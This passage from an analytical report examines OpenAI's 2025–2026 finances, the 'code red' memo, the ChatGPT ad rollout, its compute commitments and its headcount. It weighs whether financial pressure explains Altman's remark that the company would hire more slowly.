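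A former OpenAI researcher explained to Kahn and colleagues why a better model from Google would be dangerous for OpenAI. Developers who pay for OpenAI's models through its API could switch to Google's. Google could also give Gemini away, so people would have less reason to pay for ChatGPT.

### The other memo

Altman had sent staff a different memo in November, warning that Google's progress could cause "temporary economic headwinds" for OpenAI and telling them to expect "rough vibes." Writers often confuse the two memos. Goldman distinguishes them, but Kahn and colleagues attribute both phrases to the code red memo, which makes it sound more like a financial warning than it was.

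The headwinds in the November memo threatened OpenAI's income, but Altman didn't propose spending less. According to The Decoder, he wanted the company to concentrate on "very ambitious bets," including automating AI research, even if it fell behind for a while. Automating research could eventually reduce the number of researchers OpenAI needs, but the summary of the memo doesn't mention staffing.

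### What a code red meant inside OpenAI

PPC Land reports that OpenAI ranks urgent problems as yellow, orange or red, and that it had already declared a code orange over ChatGPT before Altman raised the level to red. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company's leaders had used red, the top level, multiple times before when they wanted everyone to drop less important tasks and work toward one goal.

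Altman played down the code red further in a December 16 interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win*. He called code reds "relatively low stakes, somewhat frequent things to do" and said OpenAI had declared one earlier in the year over DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. He compared them to responding to a pandemic, where acting early is worth much more than acting later, but most people do too little at first and then panic. He said Gemini 3 hadn't hurt OpenAI as much as he had feared, but had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's products.

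Altman also told Kantrowitz that past code reds had lasted six or eight weeks, and that he expected to declare one or two a year for a long time. He had reason to sound calm, since investors and customers would hear the interview, but Chen's account supports him on the frequency. An employee who worked on ChatGPT also told Kahn and colleagues that the extra focus was welcome because the company had been getting distracted.

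### The models that followed and the end of the alert

OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on December 11, ten days after the code red, and an image generator on December 16. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products as its chief executive of applications, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the alert (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). The model had been in development for months, though Simo said the extra resources had helped with the launch.

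OpenAI planned to end the alert after eight weeks, in late January, with another big product update, but it missed that date. In *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red* (Heath, 2026), an interview recorded on February 6, Simo said the company hoped to end the alert by releasing a new model soon. By then, ChatGPT's growth had returned to more than 10% a month, according to Business Today (2026). The code red may have contributed to this, but so may GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had begun developing well before the memo.

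The alert ended in early March, after OpenAI released GPT-5.4. Heath (2026) broke the news on March 6 in *Liz Reid on where Google Search ends and Gemini begins*, and Makwana (2026) passed on the details in *OpenAI ends ‘Code Red’; ChatGPT Adult Mode put on hold again*. Makwana says the alert lasted nearly four months, but it was a little over three by the dates. That was still much longer than OpenAI had planned, and the code red was still in force when Altman spoke at the town hall.

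### Advertising returns

Altman, who had called ads a "last resort" in 2024, put them on hold in the December memo. OpenAI announced its ad test less than seven weeks later, on January 16, and began it on February 9, while the code red was still in effect.

OpenAI's official reason for the ads, given in its January announcement, was that they would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying. The company promised to place the ads below ChatGPT's answers, keep them from influencing those answers, and leave them out of conversations about health or politics. Friar made a similar case at Davos on January 21. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026), she said that OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay," and that this required a strong business model.

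Money was clearly a factor too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) describes the ads as part of an effort to find more revenue sources before a possible stock market listing. When the test began, OpenAI explained in *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026), the Thai page for its notice on testing ads, that the free and Go plans need a lot of infrastructure and that ads help pay for it. Free users could turn the ads off, but they would get fewer messages a day.

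The ad business has grown quickly since. In March, OpenAI reported that, by its own measures, ads had not reduced users' trust, and it announced tests in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In May it added plans for Britain, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and Mexico. By the end of August, ads had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue and had tens of thousands of buyers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October the program covered 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

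Bloomberg's sources put OpenAI's total annualized revenue above $40 billion in August, so ads supplied less than 2.5% of it. Simo had told Heath that ads would "probably forever" bring in a minority of revenue.

The ads' value to the companies that buy them is less certain. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion figure, advertising agencies were saying on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results. Early revenue can come from companies trying out a new place to advertise, and they may not come back if the ads don't sell anything.

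### Did the memo concern hiring?

In the published accounts of the memo, Altman gives no instruction about recruitment, budgets or staff size. Reporters quoted only a few sentences, so the memo could contain a line about hiring that they didn't mention. But a hiring freeze or budget cut at OpenAI would have been big news, and journalists who had seen the memo would have had good reason to report it.

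The closest connection between the memo and the hiring slowdown is a remark by Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, at a Fortune conference on December 9. He acknowledged that the alert mattered because OpenAI's headcount and number of projects had grown so much over the past couple of years (Nolan, 2025). "For a company that's doing a bazillion things, it's actually quite refreshing," he said.

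This resembles Altman's argument at the Sequoia event that companies get less done per person as they grow. If OpenAI's leaders thought the company had become too big to focus, they might well have wanted to hire more slowly. But Lightcap described a different solution, working on fewer things at once. The mention of headcount is Nolan's paraphrase, so it is hard to know how much weight Lightcap gave it.

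Unlike a memo about costs, a memo about priorities changes what people work on rather than how much the company spends. Suppose a company has 100 engineers, 20 of whom are building an advertising system. If the chief executive moves 15 of those 20 to the main product, the payroll stays the same. Leaving 15 open jobs unfilled would instead make the payroll smaller than planned. Moving the engineers could even lead to more hiring later, when the company wants to finish the advertising system and they are still busy elsewhere.

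Altman's decision to delay advertising and shopping is also evidence that the memo was not about cutting costs. A company short of cash would normally protect the projects most likely to bring in money. He accepted a delay in revenue from new products in order to defend ChatGPT.

The memo was still related to money. OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT in 2025, according to Goldman, so losing users to Google would have been expensive. Tangermann was right that the memo was a sign of pressure on the company. Altman responded by moving existing staff, which was the obvious choice for an alert meant to last eight weeks, because new engineers would have spent much of that time interviewing and learning the company's systems.

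The code red may also have affected headcount by prompting people to leave. In February, the Financial Times reported that senior staff had departed as OpenAI moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Gülen (2026), in *“Code Red” memo triggers strategic reorganization at OpenAI*, says the newspaper spoke to 10 current and former employees. Those who left included Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led the work on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Simo, however, told Heath that the alert applied to people working on ChatGPT and product research but not to Altman's long-term research groups. Both accounts could be accurate if the shift away from long-term research began before the alert or separately from it. In either case, the departures don't show that OpenAI had decided to recruit fewer people.

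The timing weakly suggests that the memo contributed to the hiring slowdown. The town hall took place exactly eight weeks after the memo, on the day the alert would have ended if OpenAI had kept to its schedule. OpenAI was still under pressure from Google when Altman spoke about slower hiring, and that probably influenced his thinking. But a company makes many unrelated decisions in eight weeks. The code red was also temporary and covered particular teams, whereas Altman gave no end date for slower hiring and applied it to all of OpenAI.

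Altman raised the idea behind his January explanation while the code red was in effect, but he didn't connect it to the code red. In their December interview, he and Kantrowitz turned to AI's effect on jobs well after they had finished discussing the code red. Altman said he thinks a lot about how to "automate all the functions at OpenAI," including his own job.

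## OpenAI's cash burn, spending commitments and payroll

OpenAI moved staff around under the code red memo but didn't cut costs, so the argument that money lay behind the hiring slowdown has to rest on the company's finances. In 2025 OpenAI spent far more than it earned, and it had committed to paying suppliers many times its annual revenue. Whether slower hiring would have helped much depends on how much of the spending went on wages.

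### Revenue and cash burn in 2025

In January 2026, outsiders had to judge OpenAI's finances from leaks and from Friar's annualized revenue figure of more than $20 billion. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's First Half Results* that the company took in about $4.3 billion in revenue and burned $2.5 billion in cash in the first six months of 2025.

OpenAI expected to burn cash much faster in later years. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had told investors to expect a cash burn of $115 billion through 2029, about $80 billion more than its previous forecast, with a little over $8 billion of it in 2025. These amounts must be cash burn, although Fortune calls them "spending," because OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were about four times $8 billion. A week before the town hall, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's loss would more than double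 to $17 billion in 2026. This figure also looks like cash burn, since it is roughly twice the 2025 forecast.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public only in June 2026, when the independent journalist Zitron described leaked copies, which the Financial Times had verified, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Revenue was $13.07 billion, so Friar's annualized figure was about one and a half times the company's actual revenue for the year. Costs were $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

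The $38.5 billion net loss reported in headlines is a poor guide to cash burn because it reflects a $41.55 billion accounting loss connected with OpenAI's reorganization. OpenAI didn't pay anyone that amount. The operating loss also overstates cash burn, because it includes the value of shares OpenAI gave its employees, which Palazzolo and colleagues had listed among the company's largest non-cash expenses.

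The accounts also show that OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft came to $17.2 billion, just over half of its total costs. Of this, $10.59 billion was for research and development, which Zitron thinks was mostly the cost of training models, and about $6 billion was for serving customers. The other $16.8 billion of OpenAI's costs covered all of its wages, share awards, marketing, offices and other suppliers.

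### The commitments

The commitments were far larger than the burn. Axios' *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal* (2025) put them at more than $1.4 trillion over five years and noted that OpenAI hadn't explained how it would raise the money. Five years can't be exactly right, because the Amazon contract in the headline lasts for seven. Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* gives the two largest cloud contracts, with Oracle and Microsoft. By January, OpenAI's main deals were:

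| Supplier | What OpenAI agreed to buy | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion of cloud computing | Five years, starting in 2027 |
| Microsoft | $250 billion of Azure services | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | $38 billion of cloud computing | Seven years from November 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion of cloud computing | Through 2029 |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of custom chips | Starting in late 2026 |
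| Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts of chips and systems | Starting in late 2026 |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips | Starting in late 2026 |

The four cloud contracts add up to about $610 billion. For the chip deals, the companies announced the amount of electrical power but not the price. The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* reports that OpenAI's executives estimate that computing capacity costs about $50 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the 26 gigawatts in the table would cost $1.3 trillion. Adding this to the cloud contracts would probably count some data centers twice, since a company like Oracle can fill its buildings with the same Nvidia or AMD chips. The $1.4 trillion total is therefore rough.

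OpenAI couldn't pay for its commitments from its revenue, whatever their exact total. The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. "OpenAI is in no position to make any of these commitments," the analyst Gil Luria told the Financial Times, according to The Decoder. In November 2025, the bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI needed another $207 billion and wouldn't make a profit by 2030 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *OpenAI won’t make money by 2030*).

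But most of these bills were not due in 2026. The Oracle payments start in 2027, and the chip deliveries were at least half a year away when Altman spoke. The commitments were a good reason to worry about OpenAI's future, but they put less pressure on its 2026 hiring budget than one would expect from their total of over $1 trillion.

### The claim that cash could run out within 18 months

Tangermann attributed the 18-month warning to unnamed experts, but it seems to come from one person, Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Futurism had covered Mallaby's prediction in an earlier article. In *This Is What Convinced Me OpenAI Will Run Out of Money*, an essay published in The New York Times on January 13, 2026, Mallaby bet that "over the next 18 months, OpenAI runs out of money," which would mean by about July 2027.

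Mallaby expected AI companies to become very profitable once a model knows its user so well that switching would be painful. For now, most people don't pay, and they can leave for a free competitor if a company charges them or shows them annoying ads. Google, Microsoft and Meta can wait because they have other profitable businesses, but OpenAI has to keep raising money from investors.

The prediction therefore assumes that OpenAI's burn would keep growing and that investors would refuse to cover it. OpenAI's own forecasts supported the first assumption, since it expected to burn more than $40 billion in 2028. In March 2025 it had raised $40 billion, more than any private company had ever raised in one round. Mallaby doubted that investors would provide the much larger sums it needed next, even if it broke many of its promises to suppliers and paid for others with shares. If OpenAI ran out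 of money, he expected a company such as Microsoft or Amazon to absorb it, so it wouldn't necessarily close down.

Mallaby didn't say how much cash OpenAI had, but the accounts published later make his timing look reasonable. Zitron reports that OpenAI ended 2025 with just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it in cash. If it had about $25 billion and burned $17 billion a year, the cash would last

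$$\frac{25}{17} \times 12 \approx 18 \text{ months}$$

That conclusion depends almost entirely on the second assumption. It holds only if OpenAI raised nothing in the meantime, and the company raised money constantly.

Mallaby's prediction looked wrong within seven weeks, when OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment. According to Prof G Media's *This Is How OpenAI Goes Broke*, in July 2026 he still saw a real chance that OpenAI would run out of money within the next 18 months, which moved his deadline to about January 2028. The original deadline hasn't passed, so his prediction could still come true, but it was too pessimistic about investors' support for OpenAI as of January 26.

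### What slower hiring could save

Altman gave no figures for what OpenAI could have saved by hiring fewer people, but the plan that the Financial Times reported in March can be used to gauge the amount. Growing from 4,500 employees to 8,000 means adding 3,500 people. Suppose that OpenAI had decided to add none of them.

The best public evidence of what each new hire would cost comes from Britain, where OpenAI's subsidiary has to publish its accounts. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the subsidiary employed an average of 110 people and spent £258 million on them. This included £87.3 million in wages and salaries and £168 million in share awards, or about £794,000 in pay and £1.5 million in shares per person. The small remainder went to pensions and other benefits.

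OpenAI creates new shares for its employee share awards, so the awards themselves use no cash. If a company with 1,000 shares gives its staff 10 new ones, its bank balance stays the same, but an investor with 100 shares goes from owning 10% of the company to owning 9.9%. The value of the award comes from the other shareholders, who each own a slightly smaller part of the company. OpenAI may still owe payroll tax on the awards, and it would spend cash if it bought the shares back.

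The same is true of the whole company. Share awards averaged $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). The total was about $6 billion, or 0.7% of the $840 billion at which Reuters valued OpenAI after the February investment. Calcalist is right that the awards widen OpenAI's operating loss and dilute its shareholders, but they don't bring the company much closer to running out of cash.

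At 2025's average exchange rate of about $1.32 to the pound, the British pay comes to about $1.05 million per person. At about $1 million each, 3,500 more employees would cost about $3.5 billion a year in cash. Using the full £2.3 million per person would give almost $11 billion, which would seriously overstate the cash cost.

Even $1 million is probably too high. The British office does research as well as sales, and researchers are unusually expensive. Many of the jobs in the March plan were in sales and customer support. The British average could also have been raised by one-time bonuses in 2025, which Calcalist says gave some researchers and engineers several million dollars each. If the average cash cost were $400,000, the 3,500 people would cost $1.4 billion.

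OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing power that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). A full year's pay for 3,500 people would equal 7% of that amount at $1 million each, and under 3% at $400,000. If OpenAI had dismissed all 4,500 of its employees, it would have saved $4.5 billion a year at $1 million each, less than a tenth of its planned compute spending.

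The savings in 2026 would have been smaller still, because OpenAI couldn't have hired all 3,500 people at the start of the year. If they had joined evenly through the year, they would have earned about half a year's pay on average, or $1.75 billion in total.

Comparing payroll with compute slightly understates the financial explanation, however, because how long a company's cash lasts depends on its burn, the spending that revenue doesn't cover. The $1.75 billion is about 10% of the $17 billion that OpenAI reportedly expected to burn in 2026, and a full year's $3.5 billion is about 20%. If the forecast had included all 3,500 hires, canceling them would have made $25 billion of cash last roughly three months longer. That is a significant saving, but it wouldn't be enough for a company facing a $60 billion annual bill from Oracle.

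This calculation also assumes that the people OpenAI didn't hire would have brought in no revenue. In 2025 the company had about $3.3 million of revenue per employee. A new salesperson might not bring in that much, but anyone who brings in more than they cost reduces the burn. OpenAI would also spend some of the savings on inference for agents.

### Why OpenAI might have started with hiring

Still, a company short of money might plausibly cut payroll first, even though compute costs far more. A manager can decide at short notice not to fill a job, but OpenAI agrees to buy compute years in advance, and its suppliers plan around those payments.

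OpenAI's partners have also borrowed to carry out those plans. The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025) reports that Oracle had sold $18 billion of bonds to pay for infrastructure for OpenAI, and that CoreWeave had borrowed more than $10 billion to lease data centers for its contracts with Microsoft, some of which might end up serving OpenAI. These companies would still owe their lenders if OpenAI stopped paying, so they would probably resist letting OpenAI out of a contract.

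Friar described this arrangement as keeping "the balance sheet light" by "partnering rather than owning." On March 31, 2026, OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, and it had spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment that quarter. But its debts alone made the company look much safer than it was because, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*, it also had around $665 billion of commitments that didn't appear on its balance sheet.

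OpenAI's plans, at least, turned out to be less rigid than this argument requires. On February 20, less than four weeks after the town hall, Ghaffary (2026) reported in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* that OpenAI was telling investors it would spend about $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030. It had previously spoken of more than $1.4 trillion "in the coming years." Some of the difference could come from counting a shorter period, so it isn't clear how much OpenAI cut. A cut of even a tenth of the $1.4 trillion would be $140 billion, or the pay of 3,500 people for 40 years.

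But $600 billion was still much more than OpenAI had expected to spend a few months earlier. The forecast Fortune reported in September 2025 put computing costs at just over $150 billion from 2025 through 2030. OpenAI had lowered its highest target, but a company desperate to save cash would not plan to buy so much more compute than before.

A promise not to hire too aggressively could also have reassured investors, many of whom were nervous by the end of 2025. The Economist's *The future of OpenAI in 2026* quotes a complaint that in fundraising talks "you are not even allowed to ask" how much cash OpenAI burned. When the investor Brad Gerstner asked how OpenAI would pay for its commitments, Altman replied, "If you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer."

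Investors might care more about headcount than the cash figures suggest, because new employees also receive shares. At 2025's average award, 3,500 new employees would receive about $5.25 billion of stock a year. With $3.5 billion of pay, this would add $8.75 billion to OpenAI's annual operating loss, an increase equal to more than 40% of its 2025 loss. OpenAI has good reason to avoid this as it prepares to sell shares to the public.

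The timing also fits the idea that Altman wanted to signal financial discipline to investors. By February 20 OpenAI was close to finishing the first part of a funding round of more than $100 billion, so it was very likely talking to investors when he spoke at the town hall. But he could have told them directly, with figures to use in their forecasts.

### The money after January

On February 27, OpenAI announced $110 billion in funding from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, nearly three times its record 2025 round. Amazon promised $15 billion first and another $35 billion only if preset conditions were met, according to The Republic. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing to OpenAI, so part of their money would come back to them as sales. The round closed at $122 billion in March.

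ChatGPT missed an internal target of 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and OpenAI then missed several monthly revenue targets early in 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives* (Estrada, 2026). Altman would have known about the user shortfall when he spoke, and perhaps about some of the revenue shortfalls. The missed targets are better evidence of financial pressure in January than the $1.4 trillion in spending commitments, because they concern money that OpenAI had expected to receive at about that time.

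Revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter, by Sacra's figures, and $6.7 billion in the second. It jumped to $10 billion in the third. Deutscher reports that Brockman credited GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released in June, along with OpenAI's coding tools and its ChatGPT Work app.

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. Companies choose which expenses to exclude from an adjusted loss, often share awards, so it isn't comparable with the audited figures for 2025. The loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109%, so OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, down from $2.50. Anthropic had revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million.

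In these results, revenue of $10 billion and a loss of $10.9 billion imply costs of $20.9 billion in three months. A staff of 8,000 at $1 million each a year would cost $2 billion in cash over the same period, or just under 10% of the total. Costs rose by about $4.1 billion between the second and third quarters, more than a year's pay for the 3,500 extra people.

On June 8, OpenAI took its first formal step toward going public by filing confidentially. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing concerns about AI safety. Ingham notes that critics suspected OpenAI's finances influenced the decision. By December, the company was aiming to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes.

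Investors had meanwhile become harder to persuade. In October OpenAI was reportedly seeking $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By December it planned to raise no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had received $11 billion of that. Ingham reports that its projected cash burn had grown to almost $280 billion by 2030, compared with the $115 billion through 2029 that it had forecast a year earlier. After the strong third quarter, annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, and EconoTimes reports that the company's quarterly performance was almost 20% below internal projections.

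### Whether money explains the January remark

The best argument for the financial explanation is the order of events. Altman talked about slower hiring in January, OpenAI secured $110 billion in February, and in March the Financial Times reported a plan to nearly double the staff. If a shortage of cash had caused the slowdown, OpenAI would have gone back to hiring fast once it had the new money.

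That sequence gives the theory some support, but a plan to hire thousands of people across a whole company probably takes more than three weeks to prepare, so OpenAI may have been working on it before the money was secure. Later events also fit the theory poorly. From January onward, OpenAI planned for $50 billion of compute in a single year and accepted growing losses, so it was unlikely to give up employees it thought it needed in order to save a couple of billion dollars.

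Financial pressure probably made slower hiring more attractive to Altman, especially because investors were watching and ChatGPT was behind its targets. But it is unlikely to be the main reason, because hiring was too small an expense to fix OpenAI's finances, and the company raised its spending on nearly everything else. Tangermann's headline was right that a financial crunch was tightening, but the crunch came from the price of compute.

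## OpenAI's workforce before and after the announcement

The obvious way to test Altman's remark is to compare OpenAI's headcount before and after he made it, but OpenAI doesn't seem to publish its headcount regularly. Most published figures are round numbers from journalists, and the latest is from July 2026.

### Headcount from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI had roughly 770 employees at the start of 2024 and more than 1,500 by late 2024, according to CIO&Leader's *OpenAI plans to scale upto 8,000 employees by 2026*. SQ Magazine, which compiles statistics from other sources, lists 770 employees in November 2023 and 2,659 in July 2025.

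For later dates, the main source is The Information, which publishes a chart of OpenAI's leaders that also lists the company's size. Palazzolo and Muppidi (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported more than 3,000 employees on November 26, 2025, two months before the town hall. Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy (2026), in *OpenAI*, reported roughly 4,500 on March 26, 2026, and Palazzolo (2026), in *OpenAI*, gave the same figure on July 16. A reliable number for late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, is hard to find, so the table starts a year later.

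| Date | Headcount | Source | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 770 | SQ Magazine | Statistics website |
| Late 2024 | More than 1,500 | CIO&Leader | Trade press |
| July 2025 | 2,659 | SQ Magazine | Statistics website |
| November 26, 2025 | More than 3,000 | Palazzolo and Muppidi | Press report |
| 2025, no exact date | Roughly 4,000 | The Wall Street Journal, cited by Fortune | Press report |
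| March 21, 2026 | About 4,500 | Financial Times, cited by Tetley | Press report, two unnamed sources |
| March 26, 2026 | Roughly 4,500 | Palazzolo and colleagues | Press report |
| July 16, 2026 | Roughly 4,500 | Palazzolo | Press report, possibly an old count |

None of these is an official count, and the official numbers cover only single offices. The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary, which Ingham described, give an average of 110 employees in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had over 100 people in Dublin, according to The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026).

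The table leaves out two other figures from SQ Magazine, 3,531 employees in September 2024 and about 6,400 in July 2025. The first would mean OpenAI lost almost 900 people by the following July, during a hiring boom, and the second would mean it lost about 1,900 by March 2026. People would have noticed losses that large. The 2,659 figure is more believable because SQ Magazine also mentions retention bonuses for nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of the staff, which implies a total of around 3,000.

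### The Financial Times report of March 21, 2026

Less than eight weeks after the town hall, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year, citing two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report. The many other articles about the plan don't make it more certain, because they all rely on the same two people. The Information also gave a figure of 4,500 employees five days later, but that could have come from the Financial Times.

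Most of the new jobs were to be in product development, engineering, research and sales, but OpenAI was also recruiting more "technical ambassadorship" specialists. TechSpot explains that these specialists work inside a customer's organization, guiding its adoption of AI and adapting the product to its needs. The data analysis company Palantir popularized this way of selling software. It takes a lot of staff time because each specialist works with one customer at a time. Some of the work might go to people outside OpenAI, however. The Decoder notes that McKinsey and other consulting firms had already joined an alliance around Frontier, OpenAI's platform for agents.

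OpenAI had also signed a new lease in San Francisco, which brought its office space in the city to more than 1 million square feet. That is over 220 square feet per person for 4,500 employees, or about 125 for 8,000, although the real figures are higher because some employees work in other cities. The lease is good evidence that OpenAI expected to grow a lot, because it would have to pay rent even on space it didn't fill. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI expected to have 8,000 people by December, because companies often rent space for several years of growth.

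The Financial Times connected the plan to competition for business customers. It cited data from more than 50,000 customers of Ramp, a payments company, in which first-time business buyers chose Anthropic about three times as often as OpenAI. OpenAI had been ahead a year earlier. Engadget gives a much smaller gap, with businesses 70% more likely to choose Anthropic, so at least one of these accounts is inaccurate.

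OpenAI's spokesman dismissed the Ramp data, arguing that large customers sign multimillion-dollar contracts and don't pay through services like Ramp. That is a fair objection to applying the data to the whole market. But the data could still be right about smaller companies, and OpenAI's managers would have reason to worry if a competitor was winning most of the new customers among them.

One OpenAI investor described the danger to the newspaper as a "no man's land" between Google's hold on consumers and Anthropic's hold on businesses. An OpenAI executive was more optimistic, saying that coding tools had "opened up entirely new lanes" for the company, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI plans hiring surge to bolster enterprise AI push*. If so, better AI gave OpenAI new things to sell and a need for more people to sell them.

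### How fast the planned growth was

The 3,500 extra employees would increase OpenAI's headcount by 78% in a little over nine months. TechSpot gives the pace as a dozen new hires a day, which is right if weekends are included, or about 17 or 18 per working day.

Comparing this with earlier years takes some guesswork, because the headcounts for the ends of 2024 and 2025 are uncertain. SQ Magazine describes its July 2025 figure as 45% above the prior year and says OpenAI had hired 973 people by then. If "the prior year" means the end of 2024, OpenAI had about 1,830 employees then and grew by about 825. Around 150 people would therefore have left, which is plausible. For the end of 2025, the Journal's figure of roughly 4,000 is a reasonable guess, because it falls between The Information's figures for November and March.

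| Year | At the start | At the end | People added | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 770 | About 1,800 | About 1,000 | About 130% |
| 2025 | About 1,800 | About 4,000 | About 2,200 | About 120% |
| 2026, as planned | About 4,000 | 8,000 | About 4,000 | About 100% |

On these estimates, OpenAI planned to add almost twice as many people in 2026 as it added in 2025, but its planned percentage growth was slightly lower. That drop could easily be an error in the estimates. If OpenAI ended 2025 with 3,500 employees, its percentage growth would instead have risen, from about 94% in 2025 to a planned 129% or so in 2026. The rise in the number of people added is much more certain. Even if OpenAI ended 2025 with 4,400 employees, it would have added about 2,600 people that year and planned to add 3,600 in 2026.

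A comparison of the months just before and after the report avoids the year-end estimates and gives a similar result. Between July 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI added about 1,840 people in roughly eight months, or 230 a month. The plan called for about 370 a month, some 60% more. To grow from 2,659 to 4,500 in eight months, a company has to grow by about 6.8% a month. The plan required

$$\left(\frac{8{,}000}{4{,}500}\right)^{1/9.4} - 1 \approx 6.3\% \text{ a month}$$

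If Altman meant that OpenAI would add fewer people than before, the March plan was the opposite of what he had announced. If he meant that its workforce would grow by a smaller percentage, the plan fit his remark, but the slowdown was far too small to call dramatic.

OpenAI would have had to recruit more than 3,500 people, because some employees would leave. SQ Magazine's figures imply that staff left at an annual rate of about 12% in 2025. At that rate OpenAI would lose around 600 people over the nine months and need about 4,100 recruits, although it had just said it would "hire more slowly."

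OpenAI's growth up to March can't show whether Altman's remark had any effect, because people who started in February had probably accepted their jobs before he spoke, and those who started in March had quite possibly been interviewing since December. A decision in late January to hire more slowly would show up in headcount from about April.

### Recruitment and acquisitions in 2026

OpenAI kept hiring. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists senior people who had joined by June 10. Two of them were researchers or engineers. Ruoming Pang had moved to Meta in July 2025 for a package reportedly worth over $200 million, then left for OpenAI in February. Peter Steinberger, who had created the popular personal AI agent OpenClaw, joined OpenAI to build agents.

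The others were hired to win business customers. Denise Dresser, the former head of the workplace messaging company Slack, ran revenue. Google Cloud's head of partner programs also joined, and Colin Fleming had just left the software company ServiceNow to lead OpenAI's marketing to businesses. Fleming wrote on LinkedIn that with OpenAI's products, ideas no longer have to wait for "permission, budget, head count or a six-month road map," which is close to Altman's argument for smaller teams.

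OpenAI also buys companies, which adds employees without recruiting, so it could in principle have hired more slowly and still grown quickly. In March, it agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing the security of AI agents, and announced a deal for Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers. Tetley notes that it had bought Software Applications Inc. and Neptune, among others, in 2025. But these were startups, and OpenAI would have needed a great many of them to gain 3,500 people.

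The best-documented expansion after January was in Dublin. On July 27, OpenAI announced that it was leasing 8,000 square meters of offices there and would hire 250 more people over two years, in engineering and support operations. This would bring its Dublin staff to about 350, more than three times the previous number. The announcement is better evidence than the March report because it is official and gives a number, a place and a deadline. But the 250 hires equal only 7% of the 3,500 in the March plan, and at an even pace only about 50 of them would join by the end of 2026.

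Job listings suggest that OpenAI was still recruiting widely at the end of the summer. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, which tracks companies' job pages, counted 749 open roles across 33 teams on August 21. If OpenAI had hired at the pace of the March plan, it would have had about 1,600 people left to add by then, a little over two per listing. That is possible, since one listing can cover several jobs, but the oldest listing, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for more than three years. The listings are therefore good evidence that OpenAI had not frozen hiring, but they don't reliably show how fast it was hiring.

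### Departures and the August restructuring

At least 11 executives and project leaders left OpenAI between April and July 13, according to 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), whose title means "OpenAI is in disarray as 11 top people run for it." Those who left included the heads of the video generator Sora, OpenAI for Science and OpenAI Labs. Three people who had run Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, went to Meta. Simo stepped down in July for health reasons, though Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that she stayed on as an adviser.

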